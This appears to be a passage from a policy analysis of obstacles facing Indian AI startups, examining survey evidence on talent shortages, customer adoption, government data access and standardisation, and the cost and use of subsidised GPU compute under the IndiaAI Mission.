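| AI machine learning engineer | 8,986 | 62% | 5,570 |
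| AI DevOps engineer | 4,962 | 71.9% | 3,570 |
| AI data scientist | 4,683 | 56.2% | 2,630 |
| All AI jobs, including others | 53,449 | 47.6% | 25,466 |

About 90% of the 28,345 people who took the assessment passed. Most of the others in the scheme had not taken it. Of these, 14,345 had enrolled but not completed the training, and 10,759 had completed the training but not been assessed. Some of them were probably still partway through in June, so the final share could be higher than 47.6%.

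The DevOps course is the closest of these to the work Activate said was in short supply, because DevOps engineers release software and keep it running. It also had the highest certification rate in the table, but it drew only 9% of those enrolled, less than a third as many as the course for data quality analysts. If Activate is right about the bottleneck, moving training places towards operations would be a cheap improvement. Even then, an employer might not trust a short course to prepare someone to run a bank's system alone. The number of graduates whom AI companies hire and keep would be a better measure of success than certificates.

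The prime minister's target of ten million people in a year works out to about 27,400 a day, more than the total PMKVY 4.0 had certified for AI jobs by the end of June. Training at that speed can hardly include supervised work on live systems, so it will mostly have to teach people to use AI tools.

Sinha (2026), in *Technocracy Won't Debug India's Education Crisis*, criticised the announcement as part of a wider habit of answering structural problems with technology. The speech came after mass protests over leaked exam papers had led the education minister to resign, and Sinha argued that India needed better teaching, more funding, more jobs and greater equality. The point about jobs applies especially to AI training. Ray similarly warned that industry may not be ready to absorb the new workers.

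The IndiaAI Mission's FutureSkills programme is separate from PMKVY, so the certification figures above don't measure it. It can't have spent much so far, because the government disbursed less than ₹400 crore in the mission's first two years, under 4% of the approved total, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Ecosystem Everything Everywhere All at Once*. FutureSkills was one of seven parts sharing that money, and the government's early priority was compute. Very little of the programme may have happened yet, which is a reason not to conclude from today's shortage that it has failed.

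The Dialogue also recommended "talent mobility", which could mean making it easier to change employers within India or to move across borders. Easier job changes would help startups recruit from large IT companies but wouldn't add to the total number of skilled people. Easier movement across borders could bring skilled people in or let more of them leave. Making it easier for Indian engineers to work abroad might worsen the shortage in the short run, although some would return later with experience that is hard to get at home.

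Suri made more specific proposals for attracting people to India. He noted that India attracts few highly skilled immigrants and suggested visas for scientists and engineers from elsewhere in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Eastern Europe. In December 2024, the government had announced a visa for researchers from G20 countries. He also wanted four to six research centres that paid globally competitive salaries, and 25 to 30 universities that would train the next generation of top researchers. In his view, the government's strategy documents mostly recommended more courses and ignored why people leave.

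These proposals would help research most, but slowly, since a student who starts a degree in 2027 will need many years before leading a team. For a typical startup, a mid-career course that teaches working software engineers to operate AI systems looks more useful, because India already has the engineers and they could get the missing experience in months.

### Why satisfied users and missing customers can both be real

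Nearly half of the developers in The Dialogue's survey named customer adoption as a barrier, even though the users surveyed seemed receptive to AI. 85% of businesses reported a positive impact from AI, about 67% found the cost reasonable, and 79% of consumers reported a better digital experience.

The most likely explanation is that The Dialogue asked businesses that already use AI, while developers also have to sell to those that don't. Aon found that 43% of organisations in India had deployed AI and another 20% were running pilots, Deccan Chronicle reported. If a startup approached 100 such organisations and The Dialogue's 85% held for the 43 that had deployed AI, about 37 of those 43 would be pleased with it. Another 57 would not have deployed AI, including 37 that weren't running pilots.

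The true number of non-users could be higher, because organisations that answer a consultancy's questionnaire are probably larger and better organised than the average Indian business, and small firms are likely to be further behind. Other surveys give very different levels of adoption, depending heavily on who took part. In *Indian Firms Rapidly Adopt AI, But Data Readiness Lags at Just 4%* (2026), a survey by the data company Dun & Bradstreet, all the Indian organisations had AI projects under way and 73% reported measurable returns. The survey is informative about users' views, but it can't be used to estimate how many organisations use AI because its sample included no non-users.

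Fewer businesses also report a benefit when the question is stricter. In The Dialogue's survey, a business could report a "positive impact" if AI saved one employee an hour a week. Dun & Bradstreet asked about measurable returns and got a lower figure from organisations that were similarly keen on AI. Fewer than a third of companies worldwide are realising returns on their AI investments, according to FICCI–BCGX's *India's Triple AI Imperative*, a report by an Indian business federation and a consultancy. The report also found a gap in India between pilots and lasting value, though more than 80% of enterprises called AI a strategic priority.

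That gap matters a lot to a startup because pilots are often free or cheap. Ten companies could try its product, like it and tell a survey that AI had helped them. If only one then signed a contract, the startup would still have a serious adoption problem.

Price may account for some of the lost contracts. If the 85% and the 67% are both shares of all the businesses surveyed, at least 18% saw a positive impact but did not call the cost reasonable. These businesses already use AI and had chosen to spend something on it. Businesses that turned it down after seeing the price would presumably be less happy with the cost.

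Many users may also be satisfied with products that don't come from Indian startups. The businesses were asked about AI in general, so a firm that uses ChatGPT to draft emails could count among the 85% without ever buying from an Indian startup. In the Competition Commission of India's survey, 78% of the companies that use AI relied on third-party solutions. That demand benefits AI sellers as a group, but most of the money may go to large foreign suppliers.

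The consumer result is even weaker evidence about startups' sales. People often use AI as a feature of an app they already have, such as a shopping or map app, at no extra charge. A better experience there can keep customers loyal to the app's owner without bringing revenue to anyone else. Customer adoption could therefore become a competition problem, because a startup will struggle to sell a product that its customers already get bundled with their office software or cloud service. The commission warned about such bundling but didn't measure how often startups lose sales to it.

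The commission's findings don't help much with ranking customer adoption either. Startups told the commission that finding markets for their products was a significant challenge, but the ten barriers in its published ranking didn't include a lack of customers, so we can't compare that problem with the 61% for talent.

A Tata Communications survey of large Indian companies gives some idea of what holds buyers back. Prokerala's *75 pc Indian firms name AI a board‑level priority* (2026) reported that 39% of them said missing technical prerequisites limited the value they got from AI. About 33% cited concerns over risk, security and ethics, and roughly 28% cited the difficulty of connecting AI to older systems. Tata Communications sells connectivity, so it benefits when companies blame their infrastructure, but the other two complaints don't serve it so directly.

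Another obstacle is that many customers' staff aren't ready for AI. Only about 25% of Indian companies told the IT services firm Kyndryl that their workforce was adequately prepared for AI, down 12 points from 2025, according to Prokerala's *Nearly 25 pc Indian firms feel workforce ready for AI* (2026). The share fell as companies were using AI more widely, perhaps because they discovered what they lacked only once they began. Kyndryl also found that 84% expected AI agents to make material decisions within a year, but only 28% fully trusted such systems to work without human oversight. A startup that sells agents has to persuade the rest, perhaps by leaving a person in charge of the important steps.

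If buyers lack people who can use AI, the talent and customer barriers that tied in The Dialogue's survey are partly the same problem. A hospital won't buy an AI tool, however good, if it has nobody to connect the tool to its records. The press accounts of The Dialogue's recommendations include no remedy aimed at customers, but a national drive to teach millions of people to use AI could help startups' sales more than their hiring. The shortage of experienced operations engineers would remain, and rising sales would make it worse.

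## Testing the finding on data standardisation and government datasets

The Dialogue also placed a shortage of data in standard formats ahead of market concentration. Free Press Journal reported that 63.2% of AI developers, probably 67 of 106, named standardisation as their biggest data problem. This doesn't rank standardisation against talent, money or compute.

### What mismatched files do to a developer

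This example uses made-up numbers. Suppose a developer is building an app that shows onion farmers the gap between the wholesale price in their district and the price shoppers pay. One government department publishes a weekly wholesale price for each of 40 districts in northern India over 25 weeks, which makes 1,000 rows. Another department publishes retail prices for the same area and weeks. The developer has to match every wholesale row with the retail row for the same place and week before calculating the gap.

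| Step | How the files differ | What the developer does | Wholesale rows left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place codes | The wholesale file uses district codes from the 2011 census and the retail file uses current ones. Four districts have split in two since 2011. | Builds a conversion table and drops the four districts | 900 |
| Language | The wholesale file is in English and the retail file in Hindi. Two districts have no code in the retail file, and both have the name Hamirpur. | Translates the headings and names, and drops both Hamirpurs | 850 |
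| Units | Wholesale prices are per quintal (100 kg) and retail prices per kilogram. Wholesale prices in two districts are about half those next door. | Divides the wholesale prices by 100 and drops the two odd districts | 800 |
| Dates | The wholesale file puts the day first and the retail file puts the month first. | Reverses the day and month in the retail file | 800 |

The developer could keep the four split districts by averaging the retail prices of their two halves, but a quiet rural half would then count as much as a busy one. The two Hamirpur districts are harder to keep, because one is in Uttar Pradesh and the other in Himachal Pradesh, and the retail file has no column for the state. The two districts with low prices may have reported the price of a 50 kg sack, or onions may really be cheap there.

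The difference in date formats doesn't cause any rows to be lost as long as the developer notices it. Otherwise, the program would read a retail price from 5 February as one from 2 May and compare prices three months apart. It would show no error message, and the app would give farmers bad advice.

AI coding tools could write most of the translation and conversion code in minutes, so this work takes less time than it did a few years ago. But the file doesn't show whether a price was for a sack or a quintal, and only the department that collected the prices knows. Two extra columns, for the state and the unit, would have saved 100 of the 200 lost rows. Another 25 weeks of prices in the same format would lose a fifth of the new rows too, which supports The Dialogue's view that making data usable can matter as much as collecting more of it.

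### Four problems that surveys mix together

A developer who complains about data could mean any of four things:

- The data doesn't exist, as with a language that nobody has recorded.
- Somebody has the data but won't share it, as with a bank's transaction records.
- The owner would sell the data, but for more than a startup can pay.
- The developer has the data but can't use it as it stands, as with the onion prices.

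In the Competition Commission of India's survey, 68% of startups (about 28) named the availability of data as a barrier to entry, and 39% named its high cost. The survey described availability as "quality/quantity", which covers both missing and unusable data. A startup that could find no medical text in Tamil would have chosen the same option as one struggling with mismatched price files.

According to Rediff, The Dialogue considered the usability of data a greater hurdle than its scarcity. The 68% figure doesn't show whether that is true, because nobody knows how many of the 28 startups were short of data and how many had poor data.

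The commission also asked how easy it was to get data, and the answers point to a different problem:

- 10% said data was easily available
- 36% said it was not easily available
- 31% said access was restricted
- 20% said they needed permission

The last two answers add up to 51%, so about half of those who answered described data that exists but someone else controls. The commission also found that 73% of startups trained models on open data, while most of those building applications said closed data was hard to get. So the startups could get at least some public data, and the data they lacked was mainly privately held. Controlling such data could also give large firms market power.

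Similarly, only 15% of the AI developers in The Dialogue's survey, about 16 people, found government datasets readily accessible. That figure is about access, and standardising a dataset doesn't help a developer who isn't allowed to use it. The other 85% weren't necessarily refused access, since some may have found the data partly accessible or never looked for it.

Developers also run into problems with access before problems with standardisation. If a hospital refuses to share patient records, the developer never finds out that its codes clash with those used elsewhere, so complaints about standardisation come mostly from developers who have obtained some data. If India opened up more of its data, these complaints might well rise for a while, even though developers would be better off.

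The two surveys are compatible with The Dialogue's claim that usability is a bigger problem than scarcity, but they don't show that standardisation is a bigger problem than access. Seeing The Dialogue's questionnaire would help, because the 63.2% would be stronger evidence if respondents could also have chosen "we can't get permission".

In Activate's survey, 16% of the 244 builders cited a lack of sovereign datasets, which presumably means data about India under Indian control. That is far below the commission's 68%, but Activate's option was much narrower. Few of the companies Activate surveyed train their own models, and the rest have little use for a large national dataset.

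Such a company still needs its customers' data. A startup that sells a scheduling tool to hospitals has to connect it to each hospital's records, and may find a different format every time. Some of the 67 developers who named standardisation probably had this problem in mind, and better government datasets would do little to help them. Dun & Bradstreet's survey put data readiness among Indian organisations at 4%, so private records may need as much work as public ones.

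### Bhashini and data that doesn't exist

Where data for Indian languages doesn't exist, the government collects it through Bhashini, a platform for translation and speech tools. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said in Webindia123's *Data is the oil for AI models* (2026) that Bhashini began with no data for the less widely used languages. Field workers showed people pictures, recorded them describing what they saw and had the recordings translated. People can describe a picture without being able to read or write, so this works even for languages with very little written text.

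State governments now run many of the collection campaigns with Bhashini. Some pay contributors and others rely on volunteers. Goa's government is promoting the collection of Konkani data. Nag also wants to record the stories of the Lepcha, a Himalayan people, before those stories are lost. Few companies would pay for that, because Lepcha has too few speakers to be a profitable market.

In early December 2026, Webindia123 reported that Bhashini supported over 350 language models and more than 100 use cases. The platform handled over 24 million inferences a day and had handled over nine billion in total. An inference is a single use of a model, such as translating a sentence. At the current daily rate, Bhashini would reach nine billion in about 375 days, but it has been running since 2022, so use must have grown a lot.

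These figures are good evidence that people use the tools, but weaker evidence that developers benefit from the data, because one busy government service could account for millions of translations a day. A count of the startups that have trained models on Bhashini's recordings would better test The Dialogue's finding.

Data is also easiest to standardise when it is first collected. If Goa and another state label dialects and speakers' ages in the same way, a developer can combine their recordings immediately. If each state uses its own labels, developers will have to reconcile them first, the same problem as with the onion data.

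### AIKosh and access to government data

AIKosh, the national repository of datasets and AI models, is the government's main answer to the access problem. The IndiaAI Mission opened it in March 2025. The counts below come from a government reply to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025), from PIB, and from Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data*, published by the Indian research institute IMPRI.

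| Date | Datasets | Models | Registered users | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Over 300 | Over 150 | – | – |
| December 2025 | 5,500 | 251 | 11,000 | 26,000 |
| February 2026 | 7,541 | 273 | – | – |
| August 2026 | 13,970 | 329 | 26,951 | 55,706 |

The repository has grown quickly but gets little use. By August it had recorded about two downloads per registered user and four per item listed. Between the end of December and the start of August, it averaged about 140 downloads a day nationwide. The number of datasets also grew faster than the number of downloads, so the typical dataset may be getting less attention.

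Download counts can overstate or understate how useful datasets are, since a student may download ten for a course and never open them, while a company may build a product on just one. Sachdeva reports that Sarvam AI and BharatGen, a group building Indian-language models, both trained models on data from AIKosh. But the ministry set no targets for the platform, and Sachdeva found no data on whether its contents had helped anyone build something.

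Developers can't always download a dataset listed on AIKosh. Vikaspedia, a government information portal, describes three access settings: any registered user can download an open dataset, users can find a restricted dataset in a search but need the contributor's approval to download it, and only the contributor can download a private one. The count of 13,970 doesn't separate the three, so the number that a startup could download today may be much lower.

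The government told the Rajya Sabha that the National Data Sharing and Accessibility Policy of 2012 lets data owners decide who gets access. AIKosh therefore gives departments a place to share data but doesn't require them to. An official who releases a dataset takes on extra work and may be blamed for any errors in it, while one who refuses avoids both. Requiring departments to answer requests by a deadline, with written reasons for every refusal, would probably improve access more than adding another few thousand listings.

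Officials seem to agree that much of the data is still closed. On 20 August, the day after the press reported The Dialogue's findings, the IndiaAI Mission held a workshop on AIKosh. The mission's chief executive, Saurabh Vijay, spoke there of the need to unlock the value of India's data, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission organises workshop on AIKosh to strengthen India’s AI-ready data ecosystem* (2026).

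Access is also useful only if the files are good. Only contributors can upload datasets to AIKosh, and administrators from both the contributor's organisation and the platform must verify them. Sachdeva still worried that such fast growth could lower quality and recommended that a specialist team verify datasets. Without common formats, the 13,970 datasets could contain thousands of mismatches like those in the onion files.

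The mission allocated ₹199.55 crore, or 1.9% of its budget, to the datasets platform and ₹4,563.36 crore, nearly 23 times as much, to compute. A repository costs far less to run than thousands of GPUs, so the gap doesn't prove that data is underfunded. Still, the datasets platform and the FutureSkills programme together get only about 10% of the money, although The Dialogue put data and talent first.

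### Data that costs too much

The government offers the least help to startups that can't afford private data. In its reply to the Rajya Sabha, it ruled out charging for non-personal data on AIKosh for now, which helps startups when the data they need is there. But a company that has spent years building a valuable dataset has little reason to give it away, so the data that startups find too expensive is the least likely to appear on AIKosh.

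The simplest remedy would be for the government to buy licences for datasets that many startups need and share them for free. It could also pay owners to clean and release data they don't use commercially. Standardisation wouldn't change the asking price, but it would help a little because startups that spend less on cleaning data have more to spend on buying it.

### What the data protection law does to access

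The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies to data about identifiable people, such as patient records and lists of people who receive food rations, but not to data such as onion prices. A company generally needs a person's consent to use their data for a stated purpose, so a hospital that collected records to treat its patients can't assume they also agreed to let a startup train a model on their records. Lawyers in Chambers and Partners' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) expect generative AI to face intense scrutiny over its legal basis for using data, how long companies keep the data, and whether models accidentally disclose personal information.

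The law is still coming into force. Vivek Agarwal of the Tony Blair Institute explained in Governance Now's *India's states hold the data* (2026) that government bodies may use personal data when they hand out benefits, but must follow certain standards from May 2027. Until officials know how those standards work in practice, refusing a request for data is the safe choice. This caution may explain why some developers found government data hard to get.

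The Competition Commission of India saw room to open up closed data after aggregating it and removing names and other identifying details. But the details that identify a patient are often the ones a developer needs to match a hospital record with a pharmacy record. Anonymising records before joining them can therefore make the data easier to access but harder to standardise.

A second approach leaves the data where it is. On 31 October 2026 the electronics ministry released a handbook on using the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training, as Hindustan Times reported in *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). *DEPA-Training*, by iSPIRT, a volunteer group that promotes the system, describes the system's main component as a "confidential clean room", an isolated computing environment. It is meant to let a developer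 train a model on sensitive records without taking a copy away.

If clean rooms work, they could open up hospital and bank data that no department could safely put on AIKosh. They would also make standardisation more important. The developer in the onion example spotted the sack prices by looking at the numbers, but a developer who can't see the data may never notice that one hospital records weights in kilograms and another in pounds, and the model would learn from both. Whoever supplies the data would have to put it into a common format first.

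The government also has smaller plans for access to data. In July 2026 it was considering a pilot data trust at IIT Hyderabad, an engineering university. The trust would hold data for particular industries and set rules for its use, according to Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). BODH, a health platform the government launched in February 2026, tests AI models on anonymised health data, Lokmat Times reported. BODH could help a startup show hospitals that its product works, but the startup would still need data to train on.

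### Getting departments to use the same codes

Of the four problems, The Dialogue emphasised the last, data that developers can't use as it stands. The remedy is well understood. Departments have to agree on codes, units and date formats, and publish metadata that describes what each column means. The onion developer would have needed the state, the unit of weight and a table showing which districts had split.

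Some standardised government data already exists. The National Data and Analytics Platform combines data from 52 ministries and 31 sectors in a coherent format, according to Lokmat Times. In February 2026 the National Statistics Office released a trial version of a connection that lets AI tools query official statistics directly, PIB reported. This saves developers from downloading and reformatting tables, but it covers only the statistics the office publishes, not the much larger store of records that state governments keep.

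State records are in worse shape. Agarwal wrote in Governance Now that each department collects data for its own purposes and reconciles it by hand, so the same person can appear differently in different records and dead people can stay on the lists. He cited a NITI Aayog estimate that poor data quality adds 4–7% a year to welfare spending. His institute advises governments on technology, so it has an interest in reforming these records, but the estimate comes from the government's think tank.

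Agarwal also described what can happen when a government joins poor records anyway. Telangana's Samagra Vedika system matches people across databases to check their welfare claims. It recorded a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad as a car owner, and his family lost their subsidised food. After the Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck cancelled ration cards, officials approved 15,471 of the 205,734 applications they had processed by July 2022, or about 7.5%. The onion developer lost rows by refusing to guess, whereas a system that guesses keeps its rows but can harm other people when it is wrong.

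Under a roadmap agreed with the statistics ministry, states are due to name data custodians and set up bodies to govern their data by the end of December 2026. Agarwal's main doubt was whether those bodies would have real authority. A custodian who can only ask other departments to change their codes will probably achieve little, because the department that does the work isn't the one that benefits. He wanted each state to have a permanent body with legal powers and its own budget, and a named official responsible for the errors in each important dataset.

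Rajasthan already corrects some records at the source. When somebody registers a death, the state's portal also updates the ration and voter lists. Most startups will never see those lists because they contain personal data, but startups would still benefit if departments applied the same practice to data they can publish, such as crop prices and school statistics.

For private records, the pressure to standardise has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator requiring hospitals or insurers to use a common format, or a large hospital chain refusing to buy software that doesn't support one. Startups can clean up the files they receive but can't make the people who produce them follow a standard, which may be why so many developers named standardisation as their biggest data problem.

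## Testing the findings on public cloud and choice of compute

In The Dialogue's survey, 85% of AI developers use public cloud, which is usually the sensible choice for a young company. A startup that buys its own GPUs has to pay for them all at once, wait for delivery, and arrange space, power, cooling and repairs. If the product fails, the startup still owns chips that lose value every year. Renting lets it use eight GPUs for just a weekend. Developers would rent for these reasons whether the market had few sellers or many, so the 85% figure isn't evidence for or against competition.

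Besides GPUs, a startup's cloud bill covers the ordinary computers that run its website and database, storage, and often the transfer of data out of the provider's system. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that the large foreign providers bundle computing with storage and security, and that Indian startups like the convenience. Some startups never rent GPUs. They pay a model's owner by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes, and the owner takes care of the hardware.

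### What it costs to train, adapt and run a model

The cost of GPU time is the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours and the hourly price per GPU. Training a large model from scratch takes thousands of GPUs and several months, because it adjusts billions of numbers using a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model using far fewer examples, so a few GPUs can often do it in days. Running a model takes little computing for each answer, but the work continues for as long as the model is in use and grows with every new customer.

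| Work | GPUs and time | GPU-hours | Cost before any subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (Sarvam AI, as reported) | 4,096 for six months | About 17.9 million | ₹246.71 crore |
| Fine-tuning (illustration) | 8 for three days | 576 | About ₹100,000 |
| Running a model (illustration) | 2 all month | 1,460 | About ₹255,000 a month |

The Sarvam figures come from press reports collected by the website veda.ng and work out to about ₹138 per GPU-hour. The illustrations use ₹175 because the Indian cloud company E2E Networks lists Nvidia's H100 GPU from $1.80 an hour, according to its competitor Spheron. This conversion and those below use a rate of about ₹97 to the dollar.

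Open Source For You reported that in Activate's survey, 65% of GPU capacity went to running models, 21% to training and 14% to fine-tuning. The survey also found that 60% of respondents spent under $2,400 (about ₹233,000) a month, and $2,400 is not quite enough to keep two H100s running.

Low spending could mean that compute is cheap enough to be a minor worry. It could also mean that a startup has few customers yet, can't afford more, or is using free credits from a cloud company. In Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), Rahul Agarwalla of the investment firm SenseAI Ventures said that because of such credits, affordability "is not an issue in the first year". A survey that included many first-year startups would therefore find less concern about price than a survey of the same startups two years later.

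Bills will probably rise as startups move to agents, which call a model at every step. Activate found that cost was already the top barrier to adopting agents. Flat-rate subscriptions also offer less protection than they used to. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, told Business Standard that the allowances in these plans had fallen to a fifth of their peak.

### Choice, price and the freedom to leave

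In the survey, 74.5% of AI developers saw enough choice of compute providers, but the question was about the number of providers and didn't cover price or the ability to switch. A startup could have a dozen providers to choose from and be unable to afford any of them, or pick one it can afford and later find it too expensive to leave.

The result on the number of sellers is believable. Besides Amazon, Microsoft and Google, developers can rent from Indian companies such as E2E Networks, Yotta and Tata Communications. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, counted more than 18 Indian firms working on compute. But it classed only six as mainly renting out GPUs and cloud capacity, and 12 of the firms it counted had no outside funding or only seed money. A startup that wants 500 GPUs has far fewer options than one that wants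 two, which could use almost any of the six.

The Dialogue identified price as a continuing concern, but Free Press Journal and the other press accounts don't give the share of developers who find compute affordable. The 67% of businesses that called the cost of AI reasonable were judging AI products, not GPU prices, so their answers don't show whether developers find compute affordable.

The Competition Commission of India did ask startups about cost and access separately:

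| Barrier to entry | Share of startups | Startups, if 41 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cloud services | 61% | 25 |
| Cost of computing facilities | 59% | 24 |
| Access to hardware | 34% | 14 |
| Access to cloud services | 29% | 12 |

The two surveys roughly agree about access. In the commission's survey, 29% of startups called access to cloud services a barrier, and in The Dialogue's, about 25% of developers did not say they had enough choice. But twice as many startups named the cost of cloud services as named access. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two complaints were equally common, a random sample would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20, even if no startup had named both.

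So The Dialogue's most reassuring result about compute concerns the part that bothers startups least. The commission collected its answers before October 2025, and prices have changed since, but 25 of the 41 startups complained about price, and prices would have to fall a long way for that to become a minor complaint.

### What it costs to change provider

Leaving a cloud provider can be expensive for a startup even when a cheaper one is available. The startup may have to pay to move its data, and if its product uses a database or login system that only its current provider offers, engineers have to rewrite those parts. The Carnegie Endowment found that startups had difficulty moving data between providers as their needs changed, and that cloud companies were not always transparent about the credits and discounts they used to win customers.

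Long contracts also lock startups in. Agarwalla said that a three-year commitment makes it easier to secure GPUs, but that startups struggle to predict how many they will need. A startup that signs for three years also gives up the chance to move when prices fall.

A hypothetical startup runs its product on two A100s, which are older Nvidia GPUs, in a foreign company's cloud and is considering a move to E2E Networks. According to the Centre for Society and Policy, an A100 costs up to $4.10 (₹398) an hour from international providers and about ₹180 an hour from E2E through the government's portal. The transfer charge and the engineers' pay and time are assumptions.

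| Item | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly GPU bill now | 1,460 hours × ₹398 | ₹581,080 |
| Monthly GPU bill after moving | 1,460 hours × ₹180 | ₹262,800 |
| **Monthly saving** | | **₹318,280** |
| Moving data out | 20,000 gigabytes × ₹9 | ₹180,000 |
| Running both systems for a month | One extra bill from E2E | ₹262,800 |
| Rewriting software | 2 engineers × 2 months × ₹200,000 | ₹800,000 |
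| **Cost of moving** | | **₹1,242,800** |

The startup would recover the cost in just under four months, so it should probably move. Nearly two-thirds of that cost is engineers' time. If the foreign company waived the transfer charge, the startup would break even only two or three weeks sooner.

A smaller startup has less reason to move. One that uses a single A100 for half of each month would spend about $1,500, which puts it among the 60% in Activate's survey who spend under $2,400. Moving would save it only ₹79,570 a month. If it had as much software to rewrite and data to move as the larger one, it would need 13 months to break even. Its system would probably be simpler, but a smaller GPU bill doesn't in itself make software cheaper to rewrite.

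Free credits delay the decision to move. If the foreign company were covering the larger startup's bill for another six months, moving now would raise that bill from nothing to ₹262,800 a month. The founder would reasonably wait, and the engineers would keep building with the company's own services. If the rewriting then took twice as long, moving would cost about ₹2 million and take more than six months to pay off. The same developer could truthfully report having plenty of choice when picking a provider and very little a year later.

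Amazon Web Services supported the Centre for Society and Policy's work. The centre's comparison found that foreign clouds were the most expensive option, so Amazon's support is unlikely to have led the centre to exaggerate the price gap. The centre also found that foreign clouds offer the widest range of tools, which is one reason a startup might stay with them and pay more.

### The government's subsidised GPUs

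The IndiaAI Mission has brought in more than 38,000 GPUs to make compute cheaper for startups and academic users, according to Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. The year before, NeGD (2025), a government digital agency, published a total of 34,333. Outlook Respawn cited about 62,000 across the wider mission, a count that may include some of the 25,000 GPUs the ministry was planning to add in February. A further bidding round for 10,000 was under way in October.

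Private cloud companies bid to supply most of these chips, which the government doesn't own. The lowest bid sets the price for each type of chip, and the government pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. Selected companies can take months to install the hardware, so the 38,000 GPUs promised may not all be running.

| GPU | Lowest bid per hour | With the full 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Average after three bidding rounds | About ₹115 | About ₹69 |
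| Nvidia H100, one-month booking | ₹134 | About ₹80 |
| Nvidia H100, on demand | ₹153 | About ₹92 |
| Nvidia B200, on demand | ₹323 | About ₹194 |

The average comes from Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), and veda.ng took the H100 and B200 prices from the government's May 2025 tender. The ₹65 an hour that officials often quote is for entry-level chips. Even so, a startup with the full subsidy would pay about half of E2E's list price for an H100.

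By November 2025 the Centre for Society and Policy counted 194 users on the portal, of which only 55 were startups or small businesses. Another 62 were researchers and academic institutions, and 42 were government bodies. The news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) that by August 2026 the government had approved subsidised compute for 237 projects, totalling 9.318 million GPU-hours.

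Those hours equal about 1,060 GPUs running for a year. The total can't include Sarvam's allocation, which is nearly twice as large, so the government must be counting the big model-building projects separately. The 237 projects got an average of about 39,000 hours each, or four to five GPUs for a year, which is plenty for fine-tuning or running a modest product.

To get a subsidy, a startup has to submit a project proposal and a list of what it needs, then wait for a committee to judge the project's clarity, national importance, social benefit and team. A startup can avoid this wait for up to 5,000 GPU-hours, but only if it pays the full price.

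### Why so many GPUs sit idle

In October 2026 Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon of the Rhodium Group, an American research firm, reported in *Hyperscaler Heaven?* that India's domestic compute was "severely underutilized" despite the subsidised rates. They blamed weak demand for AI within India. They concluded that India is building compute faster than it can use it, and that its new data centres will mainly serve foreign cloud companies and their customers.

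Tiwari and Goujon first explain why companies are building data centres in India. The national government offers a 20-year tax holiday, and states add concessions on land, power and duties. Mumbai is the second-cheapest major data-centre hub in the world to build in, after Shanghai. Investors had committed more than $300 billion over the previous year, and Tiwari and Goujon expected data-centre capacity to at least triple within three years. None of these incentives depends on Indian startups' demand for GPUs. The United States also has more demand than its own data centres can meet, and Chinese developers who are short of chips may want to rent computing capacity in India too.

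India's large IT companies concentrate on installing AI for businesses around the world. Tiwari and Goujon also reported that Indian efforts to build frontier models from scratch had run into trouble. If few companies in India train large models, there is little demand there for large GPU clusters.

Counts of the government's GPUs from earlier in the year support the claim that many are idle. In February, the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) put the number in use at 15,114 out of about 40,000. According to veda.ng, The Economic Times obtained a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers with lower figures. Of the 33,099 GPUs that companies had committed, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 (38%) to users, who were running 7,418 (22%). Takshashila's figure is also 38% of its total, so it probably counts all assigned GPUs, including those not running.

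The problem remained on 12 October, when a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was preparing to let the suppliers sell computing power to customers anywhere in the world, at higher commercial prices, until Indian demand rose.

This would be strong support for The Dialogue if weak demand explained the empty machines, because Indian startups held back by a shortage of compute should be queuing for half-price GPUs. But the machines may be empty for other reasons. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributed the low use to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Takshashila suspected the approval process, and also criticised the portal for lacking the standard software connections that let developers move work easily between clouds.

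If startups don't need GPUs, compute isn't constraining them, but if they need GPUs and can't wait for a committee or pay their share of the bill, it is a constraint even with thousands of chips idle. The subsidy leaves a startup paying at least 60% of the cost. Running eight H100s for a month would still cost it about ₹536,000, more than twice what most of Activate's builders spend.

Weak demand probably explains a large part of the idle capacity, since so few Indian startups train models. This explanation also fits The Dialogue's finding on customer adoption, because a startup with few customers has few queries to run. The official's comment is weaker support than it looks, because the ministry runs the scheme and would rather blame low demand than its own approvals. Figures on how many startups apply, how many the committee rejects and how long the rest wait would help to tell the explanations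 apart.

### Companies that still can't get chips

Two weeks after Business Standard reported too little uptake, it reported that founders and investors were waiting three to four months for GPUs. "Right now, I don't have enough GPUs, and I am bottlenecked," said Lalwani. Suppliers had promised Juspay delivery in three to six months. Ashish Taneja of the investment firm growX ventures said a delay like that could set an engineering team back a whole quarter.

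Both reports can be true because the buyers want different things. CynLr, a robotics company that growX backs, orders physical GPU cards, and renting a remote server can't replace a chip inside a robot. Juspay, an established company with money to spend, wants dependable capacity of its own. Other buyers may need newer chips than the idle ones, or more chips in one place. The Centre for Society and Policy noted that India spreads its GPUs thinly across institutions, while training a single frontier model can take 10,000 to 20,000 at once.

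Much of this compute also depends on one supplier, Nvidia, which made at least 77% of the GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission's first bidding round. Cloud companies can compete for a startup's business while waiting on the same supplier for chips, and asking startups about their choice of providers wouldn't reveal that.

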